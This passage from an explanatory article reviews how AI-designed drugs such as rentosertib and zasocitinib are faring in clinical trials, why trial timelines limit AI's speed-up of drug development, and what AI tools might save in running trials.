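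Companies have begun to report such readings. *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes an analysis that applied six protein-based ageing clocks to patients taking rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for pulmonary fibrosis. As with other drugs given to ill people, lower readings may reflect only an improvement in the disease, and 12 weeks of treatment is too short to show whether the drug slows ageing.

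### AI-designed drugs in trials so far

As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in human trials in early 2026, but warns that such counts depend on what people call AI-designed.

That problem affects the drug closest to approval, zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning together to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". In the two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner,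 2026) reports that zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a rival drug, in a direct comparison.

Zasocitinib has the large effect and quick endpoint that Amodei's argument requires, but Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 and the FDA's decision is not due until mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Three successive 16-week trials would take less than a year. Long-term safety checks would add to that, but most of the seven years must have been spent on other steps, which faster work and different rules could in principle shorten.

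Rentosertib is more clearly an AI-developed drug. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used generative AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule that blocks it. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that its fastest projects have gone from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you’re moving with the speed of traffic."

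In the 71-patient phase 2a trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose. The trial was small, but an effect like this could show up quickly because patients regained capacity rather than just losing it more slowly. The final trial, in which the first patient received the drug in September 2026, still has a conventional design. According to Respiratory Therapy, 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in lung capacity.

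Other AI drugs have failed to show that they work. Recursion's drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of benefit, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage may not last.

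In an August 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues called AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz (2026), a co-author of the review, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage of development. They found that raising the success rate around phase 2, when companies first learn whether a drug works in patients, helped most. But much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because good data on binding are plentiful. Databases list more than a million such molecules, while only some thousands of drugs have reached the market.

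According to the review, the main obstacle is poor knowledge of which laboratory measurements predict what happens in patients, not natural waits. But natural waits are one reason this knowledge accumulates slowly. Shaywitz writes that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster. Investors disagree about what to do. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), one venture capitalist asks for more biological data and looser regulation, while another fears that AI will help with paperwork but not with running large trials.

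None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, because his 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, which he thought might happen as early as 2026. The drugs now in late trials came from much weaker systems. Those drugs do show that finding a molecule faster leaves most of the later timetable unchanged.

Companies are also using AI to run trials. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimates that an AI agent for monitoring trials could save about ten weeks in developing a cancer drug, and up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials*. The estimate comes from a model based partly on real use, not from a comparison of trials with and without the agent. Ten weeks is about 6% of a three-year trial, and people would have to spend some of the time saved checking the agent's work.

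Formation Bio, which buys promising drugs and runs their trials, claims a much larger saving. It says it can cut a trial's time by up to half by using AI for recruitment, regulatory filings and similar tasks (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). It does not use AI to shorten the treatment period, so it can save half the time only where treatment takes up less than half of the trial.

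A saving of that size is possible in rentosertib's trials. Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* reports that the phase 2a trial enrolled its first patients in April 2023 and completed its last visit in August 2024, about 16 months for 12 weeks of treatment. If everything but the treatment had gone ten times as fast, the trial would have taken about four months. The phase 3 trial should take about 37 months from its first patient to main results, which are expected in October 2029 according to the trial registry. The same tenfold speed-up would cut that to between 14 and 15 months, including 12 months to treat the last patient enrolled.
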